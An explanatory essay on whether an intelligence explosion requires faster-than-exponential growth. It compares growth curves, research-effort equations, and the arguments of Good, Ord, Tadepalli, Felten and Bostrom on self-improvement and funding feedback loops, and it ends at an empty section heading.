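# Whether an intelligence explosion needs faster-than-exponential growth, and whether funding and research attention could cause it

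## Growth curves and the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast that it soon far exceeds human abilities. People who expect one usually point to feedback, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. The idea dates from the 1960s but has become pressing because the companies that build AI now hand it much of their own work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

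AI progress over the last few years has been rapid but fairly steady, and people disagree about whether progress would have to be faster than exponential to count as an intelligence explosion. They also disagree about what could cause one. One possible cause is AI that does research. But successful AI also brings in more investors, chips and researchers, and these might speed up progress even if humans kept doing all the research.

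### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

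Good's argument includes no growth curve, doubling time or equation for progress. He argues that the process would leave human intelligence far behind, but doesn't specify how quickly. He comes closest to giving a number in a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

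Good's conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". His central question is how much extra thinking ability an AI gets back when it invests thinking ability in improving itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise reject Good's "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input, such as computing power, holds the process up.

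### Four shapes of growth

The easiest way to compare growth curves is by doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. A quantity that starts at 1 and gains 1 a year doubles in the first year, needs two more years to double again and four more after that. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so every doubling takes equally long; savings at 6% interest double about every twelve years, whether the account holds a hundred pounds or a million. In super-exponential growth the percentage itself keeps rising, and doublings take less and less time. Singular growth is super-exponential growth so steep that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which means that the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind. (Super-exponential growth need not be singular, a point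 that matters for how one defines an explosion.)

A growth step is a passage from one exponential rate to a faster one. Growth is super-exponential during the passage and exponential again afterwards.

In every column of the table, a quantity starts at 1 and takes 12 months to double for the first time. The entries give the month in which it reaches each level.

| Level | Linear: adds 1 every 12 months | Exponential: doubles every 12 months | Singular: doublings of 12, 6, 3, 1.5... months | Growth step: doublings of 12, 6, then always 3 months |
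|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 36 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 8 | 84 | 36 | 21 | 21 |
| 16 | 180 | 48 | 22.5 | 24 |
| 32 | 372 | 60 | 23.25 | 27 |
| 64 | 756 | 72 | 23.6 | 30 |
| Infinity | never | never | 24 | never |

The singular column ends at month 24 because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... adds up to 24. After t months the quantity is 24/(24 − t), which gives 24 at month 23, 240 about three days before the end, and infinity at month 24. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He thinks a singular curve can still be a good model if it fits a large part of the growth, just as an exponential can describe the early spread of something that later levels off.

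The singular and growth-step columns are identical until month 21. Someone who had recorded three doublings, each twice as fast as the one before, could not tell which process was under way until the fourth doubling. A growth step is still a large change. Although its doubling time stopped falling long before month 36, the growth step has reached 256 by then, compared with 8 for the steady exponential.

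Ord considers a step of this kind plausible for AI. He calls the time a feedback loop takes to go round its generation time. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, while designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades. AI could shorten these times, but he doubts that it could bring them arbitrarily close to zero. If the generation time stops shrinking while each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth settles into a new, faster exponential, and eventually flattens out as AI nears some upper limit. Yudkowsky had earlier used "intelligence combustion" for a gradual shift of the whole economy to a faster exponential, and kept "explosion" for something sharper.

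### The research equation

Which of these curves AI follows depends on how research turns into progress. Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general, and which Ord and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, among others, apply to AI:

dA/dt = δ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI technology, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
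- E is research effort, the labour and computing power that go into improving AI.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace of progress.
- λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, fixes how much faster progress goes when effort rises.
- β (beta) measures diminishing returns: how quickly further improvements get harder to find as A rises.

Four people looking for lost keys in one flat won't find them four times as fast as one person, because they keep searching the same drawers. At λ = 1 there is no such duplication, so four times the effort quadruples the pace. At λ = 0.5, it only doubles the pace.

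Returns diminish when the easiest improvements are made first. The owner of a draughty house can seal the gap under the front door for almost nothing and save a good deal of heat, but the next saving requires loft insulation, and the one after that new windows. AI research has also had easy improvements. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, which developers can do only once.

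Now hold effort constant. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ·E^λ / A^β

If E is fixed and β is above 0, the bottom of the fraction grows with A while the top stays the same, so percentage growth falls. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate, which gives the linear column of the table. With β = 0.5, the slowdown is milder, but each doubling still takes about 1.4 times as long as the previous one (the general factor is 2^β). Constant research effort produces exponential growth only if β = 0.

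This equation still contains feedback. When β lies between 0 and 1, a higher A speeds up the next advance in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep pace with A itself. Cunningham and colleagues give a general test, which is how much faster progress becomes when A rises by 1%, counting every route by which better technology speeds up research. If the answer is less than 1%, growth fizzles out. Exactly 1% gives exponential growth, and more than 1% gives faster-than-exponential growth, so feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. Experience outside AI points towards growth fizzling out if the workforce is fixed. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has taken substantially more research labour over time.

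So effort has to grow, and how it grows matters. A one-off doubling of the research budget achieves little in the long run. With λ and β both equal to 1, it immediately doubles the growth rate of A, but growth is back at its old rate by the time A has doubled. If the budget instead keeps growing by a steady percentage, A settles into exponential growth at λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If that ratio is 1 and effort doubles every 12 months, so does AI. If effort then starts doubling every 3 months and continues to do so, AI's doubling time also falls to 3 months and stays there, which is a growth step. For acceleration to sustain itself, the growth rate of effort must keep rising, and the obvious way for that to happen is for better AI to increase the effort that goes into AI.

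The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort and is written r, but papers differ in their notation. Ord writes r for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β in his model of AI that does its own research. Progress in that model accelerates when r exceeds 1 in either sense, so the two are easy to confuse, but their values differ. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use φ (phi) for the exponent written above as 1 − β, and write the condition for an explosion as a sum where others write a fraction. Values of β cannot safely be compared across papers either, because the level of technology has no natural units, as Tadepalli points out. A researcher who measured A² instead of A would report half the β for the same events. From here on, r always means λ/β, and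 β keeps its meaning from the equation above.

### Where the extra effort comes from

In the self-improvement loop, AI does the research itself. In the simplest version, given by Ord, AI supplies all the research labour, so the amount of labour equals the available computing power, C, multiplied by the AI's efficiency, A. Substituting C·A for E changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, this exponent is greater than 1 and growth in the model is singular, even with a fixed stock of chips.

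Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked through a similar case with numbers. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the speed of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once artificial computer scientists equalled the human ones, the workforce would have doubled and the halving time would drop to two years. He supposed that machines equal to the whole human community would by then cost $100 million, and that $10 million a year would be spent on them. With those figures, his equations reach infinity after about 11 years. He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, though he still thought a hundredfold growth within the 11 years very likely. Annual spending stays constant in his model, so all the acceleration comes from machines making computing cheaper, which lets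 the same money buy more machines.

The funding loop can work even if people come up with all the ideas. Better AI earns or attracts money, which buys research and computing power, which make AI better still. Good expected something similar. He thought that by 1980 the feats of people and machines working closely together would encourage large grants, but that enough money for an ultraintelligent machine might be "difficult to obtain without first building the machine". Unlike self-improvement, this loop depends on the decisions of investors and customers, and often on factories and construction. A lab can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. The strength of the funding loop depends on the funding response, ε (epsilon), the percentage by which effort rises when AI capability rises by one percent. Whether a given ε is large enough depends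 on r. Both loops can run together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which automated research speeds up further research while higher output pays for more of it.

In the attention loop, better AI draws students and researchers into the field, and they produce further advances. Unlike copies of a program, these newcomers take years to train, and they duplicate more of one another's work as their numbers grow. They may also work on the wrong problems. Solomonoff complained that the commercial success of expert systems, programs built on specialists' knowledge of a particular field, had drawn many bright graduate students away from the general theory of AI, which he regarded as the main bottleneck.

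These categories overlap in practice. For example, an AI that earns money and spends it on more server time is part of a funding loop, and Yudkowsky also counts that as self-improvement.

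## Must growth be faster than exponential to count as an explosion?

I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion without specifying a growth curve, and later writers have defined it differently. Some define it by how far AI ends up beyond human ability, others by how quickly it gets there or by the shape of the growth curve. The same process can therefore count as an explosion under one definition but not under another.

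### Definitions by outcome, speed and shape

Good describes an outcome in which machines leave human intelligence far behind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that this will happen but collects more exact versions from people who take it seriously. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human level. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither version requires growth to follow a particular curve. Exponential growth would produce a thousandfold gain in about ten doublings, and even the linear growth in the earlier table would produce one in 999 years.

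Chan and colleagues define an explosion by its speed, as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They concede that nobody has yet turned this into a precise test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses duration to classify a "takeoff", roughly the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research organisation, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

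Thorstad defines an intelligence explosion by the shape of its growth, as a sustained period of accelerating growth in the general intelligence of self-improving machines. He points out that "accelerating" has two meanings. Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because the quantity gains more units each year than the year before, but not in relative terms, because its percentage growth rate stays constant. Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion, yet his final wording allows for "exponential or even hyperbolic growth".

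Tadepalli has a stricter definition for an explosion that comes from better software alone. It holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, and uses g for the percentage growth rate of AI technology, A. An explosion is under way if every further 1% rise in A eventually raises g by at least some fixed percentage, however high A already is. Tadepalli chose this condition to exclude a growth rate that rises and then levels off, so a growth step doesn't count, however large it is.

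Tadepalli's definition holds researchers and chips fixed, so it excludes acceleration that results from investors paying for more chips, whatever the shape of the growth curve. For software-driven explosions, Chan and colleagues similarly require acceleration to continue without growth in human labour or training compute. Their general definition is looser because it also covers explosions in which AI speeds up hardware production.

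How fast something grows doesn't determine whether its growth is exponential or faster than exponential. A machine whose ability doubled every month for ten months would be a thousand times better within a year, and its growth would be exponential throughout. If a quantity instead took 100 years to double, and each later doubling took a tenth less time than the one before, its growth would be singular, meaning that it would grow without limit as it approached the 1,000-year mark. Yet hardly anyone would live to see a second doubling.

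### When an exponential is too slow

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, that exponential growth need not amount to an explosion. A savings account at 1% interest grows exponentially, he wrote, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". Computing power grew much faster, doubling about every 18 months for decades and improving roughly ten-billion-fold. Felten called this a big deal but not a fundamental change in human existence, because people don't value computing power for its own sake, and each doubling adds less and less to what they do value, such as better health.

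Of Felten's examples, only the savings account shows that exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. Computing grew quickly under Moore's law, but Felten objects that the wrong quantity was growing. That objection would apply equally to hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential.

Thorstad's figures show how slow exponential growth can be. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. It would take 20 years if it doubled every two years, and ten months if it doubled every month. Growth is exponential in all three cases, so knowing that growth is exponential isn't enough to tell whether to expect an explosion.

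Diminishing returns could also make growth slower than exponential. Suppose an AI does research at a rate proportional to its intelligence, and its intelligence equals its accumulated research raised to some power. If the power is 1, each unit of research adds as much intelligence as the last, and growth is exponential. If the power is 2/3, intelligence grows with the square of time, and if it is 1/2, intelligence grows linearly, even though the AI keeps improving itself. If the power is above 1, intelligence in this model reaches infinity in a finite time.

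One reply to this model is that the power has no natural upper limit at 1. If each good idea makes an AI 10% better instead of adding one fixed unit, equal amounts of research multiply intelligence by the same factor, and growth is faster than exponential. Another reply is that the model holds the number of machines fixed. If the AI's output can also buy more machines, growth accelerates even with weak returns to research, though building the machines may stretch the process from weeks to years.

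Chalmers models an intelligence explosion as exponential growth, Thorstad notes, but most authors assume something faster, usually hyperbolic growth. Felten settled on exponential growth because he had ruled out anything faster. He based this on his argument a day earlier that the growth rate of machine intelligence could not literally become infinite. The conclusion doesn't follow, because growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity.

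### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord set out the mathematics of that middle ground in August 2026. He starts with a very general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f is any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of technology, A. Most recent models assume that f(A) is A raised to some power. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power, even 1.001, gives singular growth, so these models exclude growth that is faster than exponential but not singular.

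Growth can be super-exponential even if the quantity is finite on every date. Under dA/dt = A·log A, for example, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises. If time is scaled so that A squares every year, A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third, so the number of zeros doubles every year. Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth.

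To find out whether a curve reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time it spends on each part of the climb. At level A, progress runs at speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from a starting level A₀ takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, growth is singular and the level A reaches infinity at time t*; otherwise, there is no such time. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero, or progress would stall. The table applies this test to four growth rules, using natural logarithms and dividing growth into stretches that each square the level.

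| f(A) | Time from 10 to 100 | From 100 to 10,000 | From 10,000 to 100 million | Total from 10 to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 | 4.61 | 9.21 | infinite |
| A·log A | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
| A·(log A)² | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| A² | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

If A grows at a rate proportional to A·log A, each squaring of A takes the same amount of time, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. If the rate is instead proportional to A·(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity in finite time.

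Ord thinks A·log A could arise naturally. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A. Their total output is then proportional to A·log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier preferred the same equation because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Ord still considers the zone narrow, since a little duplicated work or slightly diminishing returns would push growth out of it.

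He also gives an example in which some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continues, with 40%, 50% and so on, the measure grows 67-fold in ten months and about 80-million-fold in two years, but it is finite in every month. A reader who knew only the power models would mistake this for hyperbolic growth. If the growth rate rises smoothly instead of in monthly jumps, the curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite on every date. Even growth rates that doubled every month (10%, 20%, 40%, 80%) would never produce a singularity, because that requires the growth rate itself to reach infinity within a finite time.

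Tadepalli's definition excludes all these cases because it requires a 1% rise in A to raise the growth rate by at least some fixed percentage above zero. Under A·log A, a 1% rise in A raises the growth rate by about 0.43% when A is 10 but by only 0.04% when A is ten billion, and the figure keeps shrinking towards zero. Growth can therefore accelerate for ever without being an explosion in Tadepalli's sense. In Tadepalli's own model, which uses powers of A, the definition gives the same result as testing whether A reaches infinity in finite time.

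Measurements also can't settle which kind of growth is under way. The test described earlier, whether a 1% rise in A makes progress more than 1% faster, can show that growth is accelerating now. But whether growth is singular depends on f at every level up to infinity, and stronger returns later can offset weak returns over one range. Ord would count a result above 1% as only limited evidence for an explosion.

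### Progress in rounds

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if each gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, AI improves in steps, because each system helps build its successor, which can't contribute until it has been built. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. People often can't hear steps that short, and a smooth curve is accurate enough for most purposes, but in AI the steps can last months or years.

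Singular growth is impossible when rounds have a fixed length, however much each round achieves, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version reaches infinity at time 1. If each round lasts one unit of time and adds A² to A, A is only 2 at that point. It then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, which is super-exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Such growth occupies only a narrow zone in the continuous equations, but with fixed-length rounds it is the normal case for accelerating growth.

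Infinity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord's theorem gives two conditions, and a singularity occurs if and only if both hold:

- The generation times, the lengths of successive rounds, must add up to a finite total. Infinitely many rounds then fit into a finite period.
- The gains from successive rounds must add up without bound.

A loop can reach infinity in finite time even if each round's gains are small, but large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord shows this with two loops. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Despite these gigantic gains, no singularity occurs, because the generation times (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) add up to infinity. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 years, a barely faster decline, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches infinity after about 101 years, though it is hardly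 an explosion for most of that time, since A gains only about 20 units in the first 18 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold around 2000. He considered computers that design their own successors, so that faster machines finish the next generation sooner. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, speed never becomes infinite in a finite time. If it is n² times as fast and the first generation takes a year, infinitely many generations take a total of about 1.64 years.

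Ord doubts that the generation times of these loops can approach zero, although some are already very short. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, in seconds. But he argues that rewriting the scaffold around an unchanged model would soon run out of improvements, and the loops that change the model take much longer. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at up to three months or more. They mention ways to shorten the time between rounds, such as improving one model repeatedly after its main training, and training more efficiently, so that a model takes less time to reach a given ability. They cite Ord on the time between rounds but have no direct evidence on how much these methods could shorten it. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper uses a continuous equation that does not include generation time.

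So far no one has rebutted Ord's argument in detail, but no one has measured the quantity it depends on either. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### From a slow exponential to a fast one

Generation times might fall a long way and then stop falling. Suppose each generation doubles an AI's capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If generation times kept shrinking without limit, capability would become infinite at month 120. Now suppose no generation can take less than a month. The two processes are identical for 24 generations, until about month 110, when capability has risen almost 17-million-fold. Over the remaining ten months, capability goes to infinity if there is no minimum time. With the one-month minimum, it doubles about ten more times and then continues to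 double every month.

The restricted pattern is the growth step that Ord considers plausible for AI. He divides the whole course of such an explosion into four phases:

0. Humans do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI does more and more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed, and growth is super-exponential.
2. Fully automated research continues at a much faster but constant exponential rate.
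3. AI approaches some upper limit, and growth flattens into a plateau.

If each round added a fixed amount instead of multiplying capability, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

The plateau may also come early. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of the best possible computer, and the best neural network could fall far short of the best use of that chip. Missing training data could leave gaps that no amount of self-improvement fills. An AI might therefore grow at an accelerating rate but stop before it had left humans far behind, which would not meet Good's definition. Thorstad warns of the same problem, using world population as an example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 extrapolated the curve to an infinite population in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100.

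Any transition from slow exponential growth to fast exponential growth must go through Phase 1. If a quantity grows by 3% a year at first and by 30% a year later, its growth rate must have risen in between, and growth was super-exponential during that period, however long or short it was.

Faster-than-exponential growth can even result from two steady trends. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses what happens to the economy if AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. In the table, human output stays at 100 for simplicity.

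| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth of the total in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |
| 6 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 150% |

AI output grows at a constant 200% a year. As AI makes up more of the economy, the growth rate of total output rises toward 200%. Someone who looked only at the economy would see growth accelerate dramatically, even though AI's growth rate stays the same.

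*a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses this example to examine a test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In the table, the first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Output rises from 101 to 200 over the preceding four years, and even slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling. This economy therefore counts as a slow takeoff despite its dramatic growth.

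Hyperbolic growth also counts as "slow" under Christiano's test. If output follows the curve 1/(T − t), with time in years, it becomes infinite at T. A four-year doubling ends four years before T, and the first one-year doubling begins two years before T. The test concerns how much warning people get, so "slow" growth in Christiano's sense can still reach infinity in finite time. This fits his own expectations. *Modelling Continuous Progress* quotes him as describing AI as another, faster step in hyperbolic growth that is already happening, and labels such trends "continuous, but fast".

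According to AI Impacts, it would be rare for world output to double in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This appears to have happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

World output is a convenient measure because economists already track it, but it could lag behind progress in AI. As Chan and colleagues point out, even AI that surpassed humans generally might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Machines could then leave human intelligence far behind, as in Good's definition, with little effect on world output.

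### How the choice of measure changes the curve

The curves in this section all assume that AI's ability can be measured on a scale where "twice as intelligent" has a meaning. Chess shows that the shape of a curve depends on the scale used. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. Felten noted that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen almost linearly for over 30 years, even though computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. He found it plausible that designing machines is like playing chess. If a machine's speed at improving machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows like T·log T, which is barely faster than linear growth.

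But an Elo rating is already a logarithm of a more basic number, a player's strength. Ord explains that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year progresses linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about a third each year. Both scales describe the same games, and neither is obviously the right one. This weakens Felten's argument, because exponential inputs produced an exponential output on the odds scale. It doesn't refute his guess about machine design, which was not a finding about chess.

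Taking logarithms can also turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth. The quantity that went from 10 to 100, 10,000 and 100 million had 1, 2, 4 and then 8 zeros, so its number of zeros doubled every year. Whether AI progress is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale used to measure it. Singular growth, in which a quantity grows without bound by a certain date, is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because the quantity's logarithm also grows without bound by that date.

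However, some changes of scale remove the infinity. Ord's example is the average time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose an AI completes 90% of its tasks correctly and improves by one percentage point a month. It starts with one failure in every 10 tasks. After five months it fails once in 20, after eight months once in 50, and after nine months once in 100. After ten months it stops failing, and the average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite. That average follows an exact hyperbola, although the share of tasks completed correctly has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

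Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. He thinks the time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of the tasks an AI can complete, has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one family of computer tasks, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. So might an AI with unlimited computing power, if it could not learn tasks whose results are hard to score.

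Measuring progress in calendar time avoids much of this trouble. If AI in 2027 reaches a level that it would otherwise have reached in 2036, progress has been compressed, whether we measure the level in Elo, odds or anything else. Chan and colleagues' definition has this advantage, although it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. The definition doesn't require permanent acceleration. But because recent progress has been fairly steady, if years of it were packed into months, growth would be faster than exponential, at least temporarily, on any scale where the steady trend is exponential.

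Ord ends with a case that has no acceleration after the initial jump. Suppose human researchers alone would take AI along some curve A(t), and automation lets it follow A(10t) instead. Every stage arrives ten times sooner, but the curve keeps the same shape. If AI's capability would have doubled every year, it now doubles about every five weeks and rises a thousandfold in a year, which is still exponential growth. Ord considers this dangerous enough without any singularity, because safety work, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up to match. Each year they would have to deal with a decade of AI progress.

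## Bostrom's argument that success would attract money and effort

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that progress would speed up once an AI reached human level. At first, its success would attract researchers, money and computers. Later, the AI would make most of the improvements to itself. Bostrom's mathematics covers only the later stage, so it doesn't show whether funding and attention could cause an explosion without self-improvement.

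### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's argument (pp. 73–77) rests on one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom calls the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent "optimization power" and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Progress doubles if effort doubles or difficulty halves, so a fast takeoff doesn't require the problem to get easier. He thinks one could happen even if the problem got moderately harder, as long as effort rose fast enough.

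The effort comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world, whose computer scientists and chip makers produce advances the project can use. A project usually contributes a small share of the effort, with exceptions such as the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos.

Bostrom divides the takeoff into two phases. The first begins when the system reaches human level, and during this phase people still do most of the work of improving it. As the approach starts to look promising, researchers may work harder, and the project may hire more of them and buy more computers. If its results are public, outsiders also take an interest, and rival powers rush to catch up. Bostrom expects the biggest increase in effort if human-level AI surprises the world, because a small project could then become the focus of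 intense research worldwide, though some of the new effort would go to its competitors. He adds in an endnote that the argument assumes investors don't already believe the difficulty is hopelessly high.

Money can buy computing power quickly. Bostrom writes that in the short term, twice the funding buys about twice as many computers. A million dollars could give a program that runs on a single PC thousands of times as much computing power, but it would do little for one that already fills a supercomputer. If many projects try to buy chips at once, they bid up the price, and new factories normally take several years to build.

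The second phase begins at the "crossover", when the system contributes more to its own improvement than the project and the world combined do. From then on, any gain in its capability produces a nearly proportional gain in the total effort to improve it.

### The two cases in Box 4

Bostrom works out two examples in a part of the chapter called Box 4. In the first, difficulty stays at a constant level k, and the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, I:

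dI/dt = I/k

This is exponential growth. The doubling time might be very short, only seconds in some scenarios, but it stays constant. An AI that improves itself at constant difficulty therefore doesn't produce faster-than-exponential growth, though it might still meet a definition of an intelligence explosion based on speed.

In the second example, difficulty falls. Bostrom supposes that before the crossover, people supply a constant effort, c, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the pace of Moore's law combined with better software. Constant effort can sustain that pace only if difficulty falls as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. After the crossover, the system's own effort is added to c:

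dI/dt = (c + I) / (1/I) = (c + I)·I

At the crossover, I equals c, so total effort is twice what people supply. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. Capability has risen a thousandfold by shortly before month 18, when the formula reaches infinity. Bostrom expects physical limits to take effect by then, if nothing else does, and offers both examples only as illustrations.

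The acceleration depends on the assumption that difficulty falls, and Box 4 gives little evidence for this. Bostrom infers it from the 18-month doubling by assuming that effort was constant. But he acknowledges in an endnote that the chip industry's investment and workforce had grown. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same record would imply constant difficulty, and self-improvement alone would produce only exponential growth. Bostrom suggests that an 18-month doubling per unit of effort may be more plausible once software advances are also counted.

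The equation in Box 4 also leaves out the effect of funding. Bostrom writes there that a promising project might attract investment and that the outside world's effort might rise too, but he uses the same constant, c, for outside effort before and after the crossover. The acceleration in his second example comes entirely from the system's own work.

### When outside effort follows success

Bostrom's numbers can also show what funding might do on its own, although he doesn't work through this case. Suppose difficulty still falls as 1/I but the AI contributes nothing to its own improvement. Outside effort starts at c and rises in proportion to capability, so that an AI twice as capable attracts twice the effort. If capability starts at I₀, the equation is

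dI/dt = c·(I/I₀)·I

The table compares this case with Box 4 and two others. All times are in months, and every row starts from the same capability and outside effort.

| Source of effort | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, at a constant level | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | never |
| People, in proportion to capability | 13 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | month 26 |
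| People at a constant level, plus the AI (Box 4) | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 | month 18 |
| People in proportion to capability, plus the AI | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | month 13 |

Under these assumptions, funding and attention are enough to produce singular growth even if people do all the research. The singularity comes sooner in Box 4 mainly because the AI doubles the total effort at the start.

But the equation assumes that investors respond instantly and that their money immediately becomes useful research. The seventh doubling in the second row takes about six days, which would be too short to raise money or install chips. If investors instead set the budget once a year, in proportion to capability on that date, capability is only about 4 times its starting level at month 26, when the continuous formula reaches infinity. It is about 15 times its starting level after three years and 17,000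 times after four. Growth is still faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite because, as Ord showed, only a finite number of fixed-length rounds fit before any date.

A slow feedback loop can still matter when it works alongside a fast one. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. A chain reaction sustains itself only if this number is at least 1. Most of the new neutrons appeared immediately, but about 0.6% came later, from the breakdown of fission products. Without these late neutrons, the number would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out instead of doubling every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

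Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. He offers the reactor as a simple starting point, not as evidence about AI. The same arithmetic could apply to funding. If self-improvement alone fell just short of sustaining itself, extra investment could make up the difference. The pace would then depend heavily on how quickly the money took effect.

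### Adding diminishing returns

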